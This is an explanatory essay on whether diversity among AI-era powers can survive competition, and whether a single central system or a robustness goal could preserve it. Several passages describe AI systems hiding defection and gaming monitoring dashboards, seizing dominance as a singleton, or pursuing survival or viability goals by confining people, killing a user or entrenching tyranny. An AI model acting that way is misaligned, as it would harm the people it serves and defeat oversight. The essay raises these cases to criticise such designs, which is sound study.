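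Plex objected that such limits would not last. A capable system with some say over its own design tends to become clearer-thinking and more influential, so "boundedness is an unstable property". Systems without limits would also earn more money and gain more influence. Tang replied that people once stopped making Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. Plex thought that case was easy because good replacements existed and cost little. Tang answered that the replacements weren't yet economical at scale when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and that the treaty's deadline forced companies to develop them.

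Tang makes the stronger argument about how treaties can change incentives, but the comparison between Freon and AI is limited. Countries that kept using Freon got cheaper refrigerators, while continuing to develop unlimited AI might give a country power over those that had stopped. Plex could not name a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance that the world had held back.

They also discussed symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a larger one, as the ancestors of mitochondria did when they became part of other cells. Tang hopes that people and AI could combine this way and that the result would be more stable than ordinary cooperation, which may end with one party taking over. Tang has since compared this to the idea that wheat domesticated farmers, an example of a slower community shaping a faster one. Plex expects that larger agents would win by discarding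 their human parts, which would not help them compete. Mitochondria offer some support for both views. They have lasted for more than a billion years, but they gave up most of their genes and can no longer live alone, so a merger can be very stable even if its members lose the ability to refuse anything.

Plex and Tang came closest to agreeing on the role of punishment. Plex's example was the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where immensely powerful AI Minds run ships full of contented humans. Plex regarded the Minds as a kind of singleton, since they would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. If the Minds competed for power instead, Plex argued, a rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only lead each Mind to meet it using as few resources as possible. Tang agreed that a community which tends its garden loses to one that saves its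 resources for conquest, unless somebody can punish the conqueror.

They disagreed about how hard that would be. Tang thought that if enough large players followed the rules, they could police the rest. Plex replied that defection is a matter of degree and is much easier to hide than to detect. In the worked example, if the chance of catching a rival falls to one in 200 a round, even confiscating everything a caught rival owns reduces the rivals' total resources by an average of only half a per cent a round, and they still outgrow the carers. Tang suggested public dashboards that would show where systems depart from what local people want, but Plex expected powerful systems to learn to make the dashboards look good.

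By the end, Plex and Tang both wanted a stable arrangement at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves room for freedom beneath it. They also agreed that a community would have succeeded if it could recognise an unsafe next step and not take it. Plex still thought powerful AI would first need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as a way to make that more likely.

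### Niches, distance and defence

Variety can persist without anyone agreeing to preserve it. Ecologists explain the coexistence of competing species partly by niches. Two species can share a habitat if each limits its own growth more than the other's, for instance because they eat different foods, so whichever becomes rare finds more to eat. AI systems will have similar niches only if doing one job well makes a system worse at others, or at least more expensive. This is less true of general-purpose models, because one model can write code, answer customers and translate contracts. Price may still create niches. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, expects customer service to favour cheap, fast models over the most capable ones.

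Distance protects variety if crossing it takes long enough for the people in each place to develop differently, as Hanson's peasant cultures did. It does little to keep software diverse when the software can be copied to another continent in minutes. Distance might matter again between stars. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, which would limit the number of rounds available to a locust.

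If defenders had the advantage, slower-growing systems could keep what they already have. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that space warfare would favour the defender. In a comment on his talk, one reader guessed that ignoring the faster-growing rivals, or "locusts", would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value, but wanted serious precautions if defence turned out to be weak. Even a perfect defence protects only existing holdings, so the slower-growing systems' share would still fall if their rivals claimed most of what is unowned.

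### Antitrust and polycentric institutions

Laws can also protect variety. Competition authorities can block mergers and stop a dominant firm from shutting out its rivals, though American and European law generally allows a firm to become dominant by offering a better product. Antitrust law therefore does little to prevent the loss of variety described in the selection argument, where some competitors win by growing faster. It also needs a regulator that no firm can overrule and whose powers cover the whole market. A national authority can't break up a foreign company whose government protects it.

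The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the cases that lasted, users had a say in the rules, monitored one another, and punished a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. Larger systems were made up of smaller ones. This is polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making, often at different levels, each have some independence.

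Tang appeals to this work in reply to Plex's worry that communities could each solve their own moral problems and still together produce an outcome nobody wanted. Tang proposes that communities settle what they can locally and refer only the remaining disputes upwards. Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can punish defectors without a central ruler, which the selection argument assumes they cannot do.

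Ostrom's irrigation communities are weaker evidence about powerful AI. Irrigators can see who takes too much water, expect to deal with their neighbours for years, and are seldom strong enough to ignore all of them. An AI system might hide what it does and outgrow its neighbours before they next meet. Many of Ostrom's communities also depended on a government to recognise their right to make rules, or at least not to interfere. Each community also has a reason to leave the policing to others, because it benefits whether or not it contributes. Bostrom expects this free-rider problem to leave valuable ways of life underfunded, even if everyone wants them to survive.

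### How concentrated the AI market is

The market for AI models already has few large suppliers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that three firms had 88 per cent of the market for enterprise language-model APIs, which companies use to connect their own software to a model. They work for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, the market leader by their estimate. They surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 about how much of their AI work they did with each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations, and checked the results against published accounts where they could.

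The earlier figures come partly from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), and the latest from its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (November 2026).

| Share of the enterprise API market | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% | 9% |
| The three together | 69% | 77% | 88% | 95% |

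The effective number of suppliers, calculated in the same way as for the electricity sources, fell from about 3.5 in late 2025 to just under 2.5 a year later. Open models account for 19 per cent of usage but 4 per cent of spending.

Other surveys give different rankings. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI's share of companies' spending at about 56 per cent. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 companies that named their main platform for running AI agents. Of these, 33 per cent named OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic. These surveys measure different things, so they don't refute Menlo's figures. They do make Menlo's ranking less certain than the broader finding that a few firms dominate.

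Concentration hasn't yet become lock-in, the point at which an arrangement is too stable to correct. OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, and Google lost more than half of its share in one. In Kharazian's figures from the payments company Ramp, 44.8 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, a possible new challenger, rose by 2.2 percentage points in a month to 6.3 per cent. Only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least half of those must have paid both leaders, which means many businesses already have a second supplier. But the top 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the two leaders' revenue, so a small group of similar customers strongly influences which suppliers survive.

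Menlo Ventures attributes the concentration in these figures to customers paying for the most capable models. The figures don't show competition eroding anyone's values, but a company can lose customers by keeping a principle that makes its model less capable, and the selection argument starts from that pressure. Market shares also show only how the market is divided among companies, and different companies' models may still make the same mistakes.

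### Who protects the diversity

Bostrom argues that no local power could solve the problem. A country could tax the systems that spend nothing on what it values and subsidise those that do, but it would then have the same disadvantage against other countries that the subsidised systems had against their rivals. Selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level". Countries that foresaw this might abandon their values before any rival overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process, because it would have no competitors.

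This conclusion relies on the same assumptions as the worked example. Rich countries have spent heavily on pensions and health care for decades without losing out to countries that spend little. Some of that spending pays for itself by keeping workers healthy and willing to take risks, and borders and armies protect the rest from competition. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this will continue, since a state that no longer needs its workers gets much less back from looking after them.

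If the natural protections weaken, keeping the world diverse may require an authority that is not one of the competitors. This could be an alliance rather than a single ruler. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton, but pluralists could also accept one if the members together could overrule any one member and no member could overrule the rest. This works only while each member is weaker than the others combined. In the worked example, the rivals no longer meet that condition after about 457 rounds. The carers could enforce a rule most easily in the first hundred rounds, when the rivals have less than 3 per cent of the resources, but hardly anyone can see a reason to act that early.

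## Whether one central system could contain the diversity itself

An authority strong enough to protect diversity might also be able to maintain it within a single system. If hundreds of separate societies survive shocks better than one uniform society, a central planner could set up hundreds and leave them alone, stepping in only to prevent a war or the release of a pathogen. The planner can copy any decentralised arrangement and improve on it wherever coordination helps, so central planning should never do worse. This replication argument is the strongest case for a single system, because its supporters can agree with nearly everything pluralists say about diversity and dispute only the premise that no central system can supply the same protection.

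### The replication argument

Let D be the set of arrangements that independent actors could bring about, and C the set that a central planner could impose. If the planner can impose anything the independent actors could bring about, D lies inside C. For any measure of value V, the best arrangement in C is then at least as good as the best in D:

max V over C ≥ max V over D.

Economists reach a similar conclusion from the revelation principle, under which a central office can match any division of authority by having everyone report what they know and then telling them what to do. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein write in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* that where the principle applies, delegation is at best as good as central decision-making and often worse. They study what changes when contracts can distinguish only a limited number of contingencies. Planning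 for shocks always has that limit, because nobody can list unforeseen shocks in advance.

The inequality is trivially true, so the argument depends on four premises about the planner:

1. **Objective.** The planner's V is the right measure of value.
2. **Information.** The planner knows enough to find a good arrangement and to tell when stepping in would help.
3. **Restraint.** The planner leaves the parts alone the rest of the time.
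4. **Reliability.** The planner does not itself fail.

A planner with a mistaken objective repeats the mistake in every part it sets up. It could reduce this danger by letting the parts pursue different goals, but it would still need a standard for deciding which parts get land, money or protection.

The premises about restraint and reliability affect the inequality itself. A hundred societies under an authority that could overrule them differ from a hundred societies with nobody above them, even while the authority does nothing. So, strictly speaking, D does not lie inside C. The planner can only imitate a decentralised arrangement, and it remains to ask how good the imitation can be.

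### Why one firm doesn't run the whole economy

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, examines the same argument about firms. A large firm could buy one of its suppliers, let it carry on as before, and use its authority only when coordination would bring a net gain. Williamson calls this selective intervention. If it worked, the combined firm would sometimes do better than separate firms and never do worse, and repeated mergers would end with one firm running the entire economy.

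For the merger to work as described, the two sides must make four promises. The buyer promises that the supplier will keep its profits, that it will intervene only when this brings a net benefit, and that it will reveal and share the gains honestly. The supplier promises to take care of machines it no longer owns. Williamson points out that none of these promises is self-enforcing. The buyer controls the accounts and can shift profit to itself by changing the prices that one division charges another. Careless use of a machine is discovered late and is hard to prove. Managers in a larger firm also spend more effort on internal politics. The supplier therefore has weaker incentives than it had as an independent firm, even if the buyer never interferes.

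A society under a central authority would have similar doubts about a promise not to interfere. It might store less grain if it expected the authority to requisition its stocks in a bad year, or take more risks if it expected a rescue. The copy would then be less robust than the original.

Interference also does damage when managers mean well. *More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, where intervention from the top made it hard to sustain an experiment with a very flat, decentralised organisation. Trade unions, concern for reputation and distance from the details can all make it harder for top managers to interfere. But game-theoretic work mentioned in the same article finds that a well-behaved headquarters typically has to pass up some chances to create value, so a planner whose promise not to interfere is perfectly credible must give up some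 gains from coordination.

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that independent firms break promises too. A supplier may demand a higher price once its customer can no longer switch to another. Courts limit this where they work well, but in countries without a stable rule of law, people may keep promises better within firms than in markets. The objection is even stronger for relations between states, because no court can force a powerful state to honour a treaty. Williamson's own test is to compare an existing arrangement only with alternatives that people could put in place. By that test, pluralists must show that a central authority would do more harm by breaking its promises than independent powers do by breaking theirs.

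A singleton would nevertheless have particular trouble making a credible promise of restraint. Even the largest firm faces courts, and its staff can leave for a competitor. A singleton has no rival or superior that could hold it to its word. An AI system might commit itself through its own code, which a firm's owner cannot do. But a rule against all intervention would give up the benefits of coordination, while a rule that allowed any helpful intervention would leave the system to judge what was helpful. The most credible promise would limit intervention to a short list of acts that others could easily recognise, such as stopping the release of a pathogen.

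### What a centre can know

Hayek argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planning is difficult because much of what a planner needs to know never exists in one place. This knowledge consists of facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose these facts because compiling them means treating items that differ in location or quality as if they were the same.

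Markets can use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people who use tin economise, though most don't know why the price rose. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so his argument is about adapting to disturbances as much as efficiency in normal times.

A central planner that replicates a diverse system can accept nearly all of Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. Hayek concludes that a planner would have to find some way of leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", and it could do so by letting local people decide and prices adjust. Dispersed knowledge is a greater obstacle to selective intervention, where the planner steps in only when it would help. To do that, the planner has to know what will happen if it doesn't step in, which depends on local facts it lacks.

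AI may reduce the obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it turns local know-how into data that can travel, and lets one decision-maker process far more of it. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, and the headquarters can process information about only K of the managers' operations. Coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working without headquarters would get a share α of the uncoordinated return. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

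λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 managers and α is one half. If headquarters can handle ten operations, centralising is guaranteed to be better in the model only if coordination multiplies returns about fifteenfold. If headquarters can handle all 100, a multiple of about 1.5 is enough.

Retailers moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge out of headquarters. Much of a café chain's expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, and a café owner who could get it from an AI system might no longer need the chain.

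Both sides of this exchange focus mainly on who can produce more, not on who copes better with shocks. The exceptions that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow are more informative about shocks than their main result. They acknowledge that systems trained on past data handle common situations well but can fail in rare ones, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, when people have to react quickly. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves. But the centre has no past data to learn from when a shock is unprecedented, and the people it hits will usually know about it first.

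### Varied responses and separate authorities

In the 1950s the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which sets how many different responses a system needs to keep itself steady. Suppose twelve kinds of shock can strike, and under any one response each kind leads to a different outcome. A system with three responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/3, or four. To reach the same outcome whatever happens, it needs twelve responses.

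Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one condition of being in control. Besides the range of available actions, they consider how often a system can act and whether its decisions use the power it has. A response does nothing to steady the system if it comes too late or can't reach where the trouble is.

Ashby's law requires varied responses but not separate authorities. A single ministry with twelve emergency plans satisfies it as well as twelve ministries with one plan each. But the single ministry must also be able to tell apart the twelve kinds of shock its plans are for. If its reports sort them into only three groups, it can match at most three plans to them. Local authorities that see the trouble directly don't depend on those reports. Ashby's law and Hayek's argument therefore count against a centre that makes every decision itself, but not against one that delegates.

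### How varied a singleton could be

Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". A superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants and select among them, to increase its internal diversity. A good singleton might also deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies to reduce the danger of stagnation or bad government.

That danger is smaller in a world of separate states, because they limit one another's failures. Bostrom notes that neighbours may overtake or invade a ruinously governed state, some of its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run societies abroad. A singleton could preserve emigration and good examples among its member societies, which would help if one of them failed. But if the centre itself failed, people would have nowhere else to go and no independent society to learn from.

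Suppose a singleton contains ten societies, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of collapsing within a century. The chance that all ten collapse is about one in ten million. If the centre has a 1 per cent chance of turning destructive and ruining everyone, the chance of losing everything rises to just over 1 per cent. Almost all of that risk comes from the centre, so adding more societies would barely reduce it. The centre makes total loss less likely only if it reduces some other risk to everyone, such as a world war, by more than one percentage point.

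Internal diversity may also be less secure than it looks. Bostrom's superintelligent singleton would increase its diversity if that served its goals, so it could also reduce diversity when it saw no benefit. Reserves against rare shocks look useless most of the time, which is why Deutsche Bahn's managers cut theirs. A singleton that planned further ahead might keep its reserves, but its member societies could not force it to.

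Wolf Tivy's Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* rejects the whole idea, arguing that minds and polities can never be fully unified. Any large agent needs specialised parts, and their practical interests diverge even if they share the same ultimate values. Success also changes the world until the agent's original values no longer fit it. Tivy thinks minds and polities hold together only while they pursue narrow actions against outside resistance, which a singleton, having no rivals, would not face. Tivy also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results as signs that stable rational agency may be impossible.

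The usual reply is that a singleton needs only enough unity to act. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent". States whose ministries disagree still collect taxes and defend their borders, and an authority that existed only to stop pathogens and wars would need agreement on little else. The mathematical point is weak because the theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, and a system may remain stable even if it can't prove that it will.

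Tivy is more persuasive about how long unity lasts. Empires do break up, and a singleton might split into factions that fight for control of the centre. These factions would be diverse, but they would all want the same thing and might have lost the ability to live apart, so they would offer little of the protection that pluralists hope for. The eventual collapse of a bad singleton is not very reassuring either, because it could do irreversible damage in even a short period of unity.

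### Unified China and divided Europe

History offers a rough test of the reliability premise. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) compares China proper with western Europe, which is similar in size. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300, and after Rome no empire united a large part of it for more than a few decades.

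China's population fluctuated more than Europe's. It fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions, and the collapse of the Yuan dynasty in the following century may have caused a further fall of up to a quarter. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death. Wars were more frequent in Europe, but before 1750 only two of them killed more than five million people. China had five wars that deadly, and its worst wars destroyed or nearly destroyed entire empires.

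Ko and colleagues explain the difference with a model of defence and taxation. In their model, a single empire avoids wasteful competition between states, so it can tax less and grow faster in peacetime, but it is more exposed when its defences fail. Several states together spend more on defence and protect more places. This fits tax records from 1750, when revenue per person equalled about 27 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and about 6 per cent in China. If the model is right, Europe's higher taxes were in effect insurance against collapse.

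The threat from the steppe seriously confounds the comparison. China suffered six of the seven major waves of nomadic invasion since the first century AD, and Europe suffered two. Ko and colleagues argue that this threat gave China a reason to unite, and estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. The attacks also killed people and destroyed dynasties, so China's population could have been more volatile than Europe's even if unification had not made it more vulnerable.

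Timing provides some evidence against this alternative. The two regions show no visible difference in volatility before 400, when empires ruled both, or between 400 and 600, when both were fragmented. The difference appears only after China reunited and Europe did not. But the population estimates that cover both regions are 50 to 200 years apart, so the early periods contain very few data points. Some of the recorded losses in China also reflect undercounting, because a collapsing state loses track of people who are still alive. Official records show a fall from more than 50 million people to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed, whereas a modern estimate for the late third century is 23 million.

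### Grain procurement in the Great Famine

China's Great Famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, bears most directly on the information premise. Meng, Qian and Yared calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015) that rural areas as a whole retained almost three times as much food as they needed to avoid high mortality, even after the state had taken its share. They also find that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years.

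Their explanation is that the state set each region's grain quota in advance and didn't adjust it to the harvest. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons to survive. Region A usually produces 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by a fifth. The state takes a fixed amount from each region, set so that everyone consumes the same amount on average.

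| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken (−) or supplied (+) by the state | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the more productive region starves. The two regions still produce 336 tons together, so a state that adjusted its quotas after the harvest could give everyone 112 tons. In Ashby's terms, this state has the same response to every harvest.

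Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based quotas on output from two or more years earlier. Mao and his followers made the delay worse by refusing to believe reports of low output. The Standing Committee made nearly all procurement decisions, and Mao also cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

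Local leaders sometimes under-reported harvests to keep grain and sometimes exaggerated them to win promotion. Fixed quotas gave them less reason to lie because the quotas didn't depend on their reports. The revelation principle assumes that a planner can design a system in which people report truthfully, and can then act on those reports. The Chinese state limited the damage from false reports partly by ignoring all current reports, including accurate ones.

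A defender of central planning can fairly answer that this state wasn't trying to replicate a decentralised system. It had banned private trade and private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving, which removed ways they might have protected themselves. The famine is strong evidence against a planner that makes every decision on old information, but much weaker evidence against one that delegates. Markets don't prevent every famine either. In Bengal in 1943, many rural workers couldn't afford food from regions that had a surplus. According to Meng and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in economies without markets. That share depends heavily on this one famine, since the century's total was only about 70 million.

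### What division costs and what coordination can do

Independent powers can also destroy one another, which is the main reason to want a central authority. The Thirty Years War, the one European war that Ko and colleagues rank with the deadliest in China, devastated the Holy Roman Empire, which may have contained as many as 1,000 sovereign states. In the twentieth century, independent states fought two world wars that killed tens of millions of people. These wars support the claim that coordination would bring large gains, but they don't show that a central authority would reliably deliver them. Unified China had fewer wars, but when its central government fell, the fighting could be just as deadly.

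The eradication of smallpox shows how large the gains can be. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. As long as it survived in any country, every other country was exposed and had to keep vaccinating. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, with vaccine from the United States and the Soviet Union, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The campaign also used local knowledge. When a team in eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine, it vaccinated only the people around each outbreak, and this worked so well that other countries adopted the method.

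The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out Freon and related chemicals, dealt with a similar problem, because emissions from any one country harmed all countries. Every UN member eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, and a shared fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Production of the main chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

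Both successes are evidence for coordination, but neither needed a singleton. The World Health Organization could not compel any government to admit its teams, and states joined the Montreal Protocol by choice, though under pressure from its trade rules. These cases show that a pluralistic arrangement can sometimes achieve what advocates of a single authority want from it. But they were favourable cases, because no country gained a military advantage by keeping smallpox or refrigerants. They are also famous because they succeeded, whereas the World Health Organization's earlier campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, ended in 1969 without reaching its goal.

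There are too few cases to separate the effect of central authority from the effects of geography, technology and ideology. The centuries of Chinese and European history also aren't independent trials. Each period of unity in China strengthened institutions, such as the imperial examinations, that made the next one more likely, so eighteen centuries provide much less evidence than eighteen separate countries would.

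None of these cases involved a singleton, so the reliability premise remains untested where it matters most. Every Chinese dynasty had neighbours who kept their own farms, skills and governments when it fell. Even the government responsible for the Great Famine began to import large amounts of wheat from Canada and Australia in 1961. A central system that covered the whole world would have no outside suppliers.

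## Robustness as the goal given to an AI

Any central system needs an objective, and people disagree about what a good one would be. They disagree much less about whether civilisation should survive. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a libertarian may want very different futures, but none of those futures can happen unless civilisation lasts. Nearly everyone might therefore accept an AI whose goal was to keep civilisation robust, without first having to agree on what is good.

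*The superorganism model for aligning AI* recommends aligning AI with what human society as a whole should become, since people can't agree on what is best for them. It expects this to give humanity a viable long-term future. It compares society to an organism with people as its cells, which raises a concern because a healthy body constantly kills damaged cells for the good of the whole.

Agreement on survival is wide but not complete. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that arguments over whose values an AI should serve could derail cooperation on shared goals such as preventing the Earth's destruction. *AI alignment with humans but with which humans* mentions a few groups that reject even survival, such as anti-natalists and eco-extremists who advocate human extinction. A more serious difficulty is that most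 people want civilisation to survive for the sake of other things, which a goal of survival alone leaves out.

Robustness as a goal also differs from what engineers usually mean by a robust AI, which is one that stays reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and so failed when the background changed. This kind of reliability is compatible with any goal, so a very reliable AI could serve a dictator. An AI whose goal is to protect civilisation could also lack it, and fail when it meets an unfamiliar shock.

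### Four versions of the goal

De Lara (2017), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, calls a system resilient if some strategy can bring it onto an acceptable course whatever happens, using only what the decision-maker knows at the time. At least four meanings of "acceptable" would make plausible goals for an AI. Let π be the AI's strategy and S a set of shocks.

1. Survival: choose π to maximise P(civilisation exists at time T).
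2. Worst case: choose π to minimise the largest loss, L(π, s), over all shocks s in S.
3. Recovery: choose π to minimise the longest recovery time, R(π, s), over all shocks s in S, where R is how long society takes to return to a reference state.
4. Viability: choose π so that the state of the world, x(t), stays inside a set of acceptable states, K, at every time t.

An AI that maximises the chance that civilisation survives to year T will make any sacrifice that raises this chance, however slightly, because nothing else counts. Suppose that free travel adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a pandemic that ends civilisation. Over a thousand years, this lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. Most people would accept that risk to see their families, but the AI would ban travel, and if sealed shelters were safer still, it would confine everyone to them. It would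 also have no reason to leave anything for the year after T. *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010) describes paths that maximise the time before a system leaves acceptable conditions. An AI with that goal would have no deadline, but it would still give no weight to how well people live within those conditions.

An AI that minimises the worst loss ignores how likely each shock is. One plan might lose 50 per cent of the population in the worst shock and 1 per cent in every other, while a second loses 49 per cent in all of them. The AI will choose the second. If it measures loss by the number of deaths, it can improve its score by keeping the population small, since a world of a million people can't lose more than a million. If S includes a shock that nobody could survive, every plan has the same worst case and the objective can't be used to choose between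 them.

An AI given the recovery goal would maximise Holling's engineering resilience. Societies recover fastest if they are simple and have little that takes long to rebuild. An old forest needs centuries to regrow and a pine plantation only decades, so if the reference state specifies only tree cover, the AI does better by felling the old forest and planting pines. It would also count progress as damage. An AI built in 1800, with the world of that year as its reference state, would have treated the abolition of slavery as a disturbance and reversed it as fast as it could. De Lara's framework allows the target to be a path instead of a fixed state, which leaves room for growth and reform, but somebody would have to decide in advance which paths are acceptable.

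### Staying inside acceptable limits

The viability goal looks the most promising because it doesn't require maximising anything. It comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) contrast this theory with optimal control, which assumes that a decision-maker controls the system, knows the future perfectly and chooses the best path once and for all at the start. They argue that biological and social systems don't meet these conditions. Such systems have no target, but they must stay "alive" by remaining within certain constraints.

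Aubin and Cellina's central theorem is that, under some technical assumptions, a system can stay inside K from every starting point in K if and only if, at each point, it can move in at least one direction that doesn't lead out of K. When this condition fails, the system can stay inside K forever only from some starting points, which form the viability kernel.

A car heading for a wall shows the difference between K and its kernel. Let K contain every state in which the car hasn't hit the wall. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the car is travelling at that speed 30 metres from the wall, it is undamaged and still inside K, but it is outside the kernel because no driver can stop it in time. The distinction matters for robustness because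 a society can be in good condition when it is already too late to prevent a collapse. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the same idea to a lake and a neighbouring farm.

*Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) describes a "safe and just operating space" for the whole planet. Its upper limits are ecological, and its lower limits are the material flows that people need for a decent life. According to the paper, humanity has already crossed four of the ecological limits: climate change, biodiversity loss, land use and nutrient cycling. An AI given this space as its goal would therefore start outside K and first have to get back in.

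De Lara, Martinet and Doyen (2010), in *Risque et durabilité*, measure such a return by the "time of crisis", the number of periods in which society breaks at least one limit. They suggest reading it as the number of generations that miss the standard. This count does not measure how badly a generation misses the standard, so an AI that minimised it might let one generation starve to spare two later ones a slight shortage.

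Inside the kernel, a viability goal puts much less pressure on an AI. De Lara and colleagues show that the goal amounts to a "degenerate" optimisation problem, in which every path that respects the limits scores 1 and every other path scores 0. Many paths usually tie for the best score, so if people are already safe, the AI can't raise its score by confining them.

The pressure to maximise returns when no strategy is certain to respect the limits, because De Lara and colleagues then rank strategies by their probability of doing so. They present this as an advantage, since economists had complained that viability theory doesn't rank its options. For a powerful AI it is a drawback, because maximising the probability of staying inside K has the same fault as maximising the probability of survival. The AI would give up anything that K doesn't protect for a tiny increase in that probability.

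The content of the limits would also matter a great deal. An AI has no reason to feed people better than the required minimum, and it can satisfy some limits by getting rid of whatever they apply to. For example, it could meet a limit on hunger by leaving nobody alive. *There is only one goal or drive* imagines an AI that manages someone's calendar and might kill its user to make sure the user is never double-booked again.

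### Resilient tyranny

A longer list of limits could rule out many of these outcomes, but no list would answer the central objection to robustness as a goal, which is that it preserves whatever people apply it to. De Lara's framework takes the set of acceptable paths as an input. If a ruling party defines acceptable paths as those on which it stays in power, the same mathematics describes how to keep the party in power.

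Bad governments can be very resilient even without such help. North Korea's government has survived the loss of Soviet aid, a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the deaths of two leaders. An AI given the goal of robustness would treat a protest movement as another shock for the regime to withstand. If the AI cut a regime's chance of falling each year from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, the regime's average lifespan would rise from 50 years to 5,000, which would amount to lock-in for anyone living under it.

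Deciding what to preserve brings back the dispute about values that the goal of robustness was supposed to avoid. Two people can agree that civilisation must survive and still disagree about whether it has survived if everyone lives under one religious law, or if digital minds have replaced biological humans. A government may sincerely believe that its own constitution is part of what has to last. People agree only that civilisation should avoid what everyone would call extinction, so in all other cases an AI would have to act on an answer that people don't share.

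### Tekofsky's proposal and the Goodhart objection

In *Research Notes*, Tekofsky tries to avoid the dispute by choosing goals that help with almost any other goal. Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Tekofsky turns these into final goals for humanity: survival, self-determination, self-improvement, invention and growth. An AI that served these goals would leave people free to choose their own religion or morality. Pursuing all five also rules out the worst results of pursuing survival alone, since keeping people in a "human zoo" would prevent growth, and keeping their brains in vats would deny them self-determination.

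One commenter objected that the proposal was open to Goodhart's curse. The commenter argued that if an AI optimises for anything other than what civilisation ultimately values, the result will look bad by those values. Tekofsky replied that no obvious case came to mind, and that the outcome might be good if someone found the ideal way to implement the five goals.

The proposal's goals apply to humanity as a whole, not to individuals, and it explicitly allows an AI to put the majority's self-determination above a minority's. An AI could therefore persecute a few million people without doing much worse on any of the five goals. Another commenter pointed out that "self-improvement" seems uncontroversial only because everyone reads it differently. Some people think of self-help books and others of redesigning the human body, and an AI that settled on biological engineering might help extreme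 eugenicists gain power. Tekofsky agreed that the next step would have to be making the goals precise, but people with different values would disagree about how to do that.

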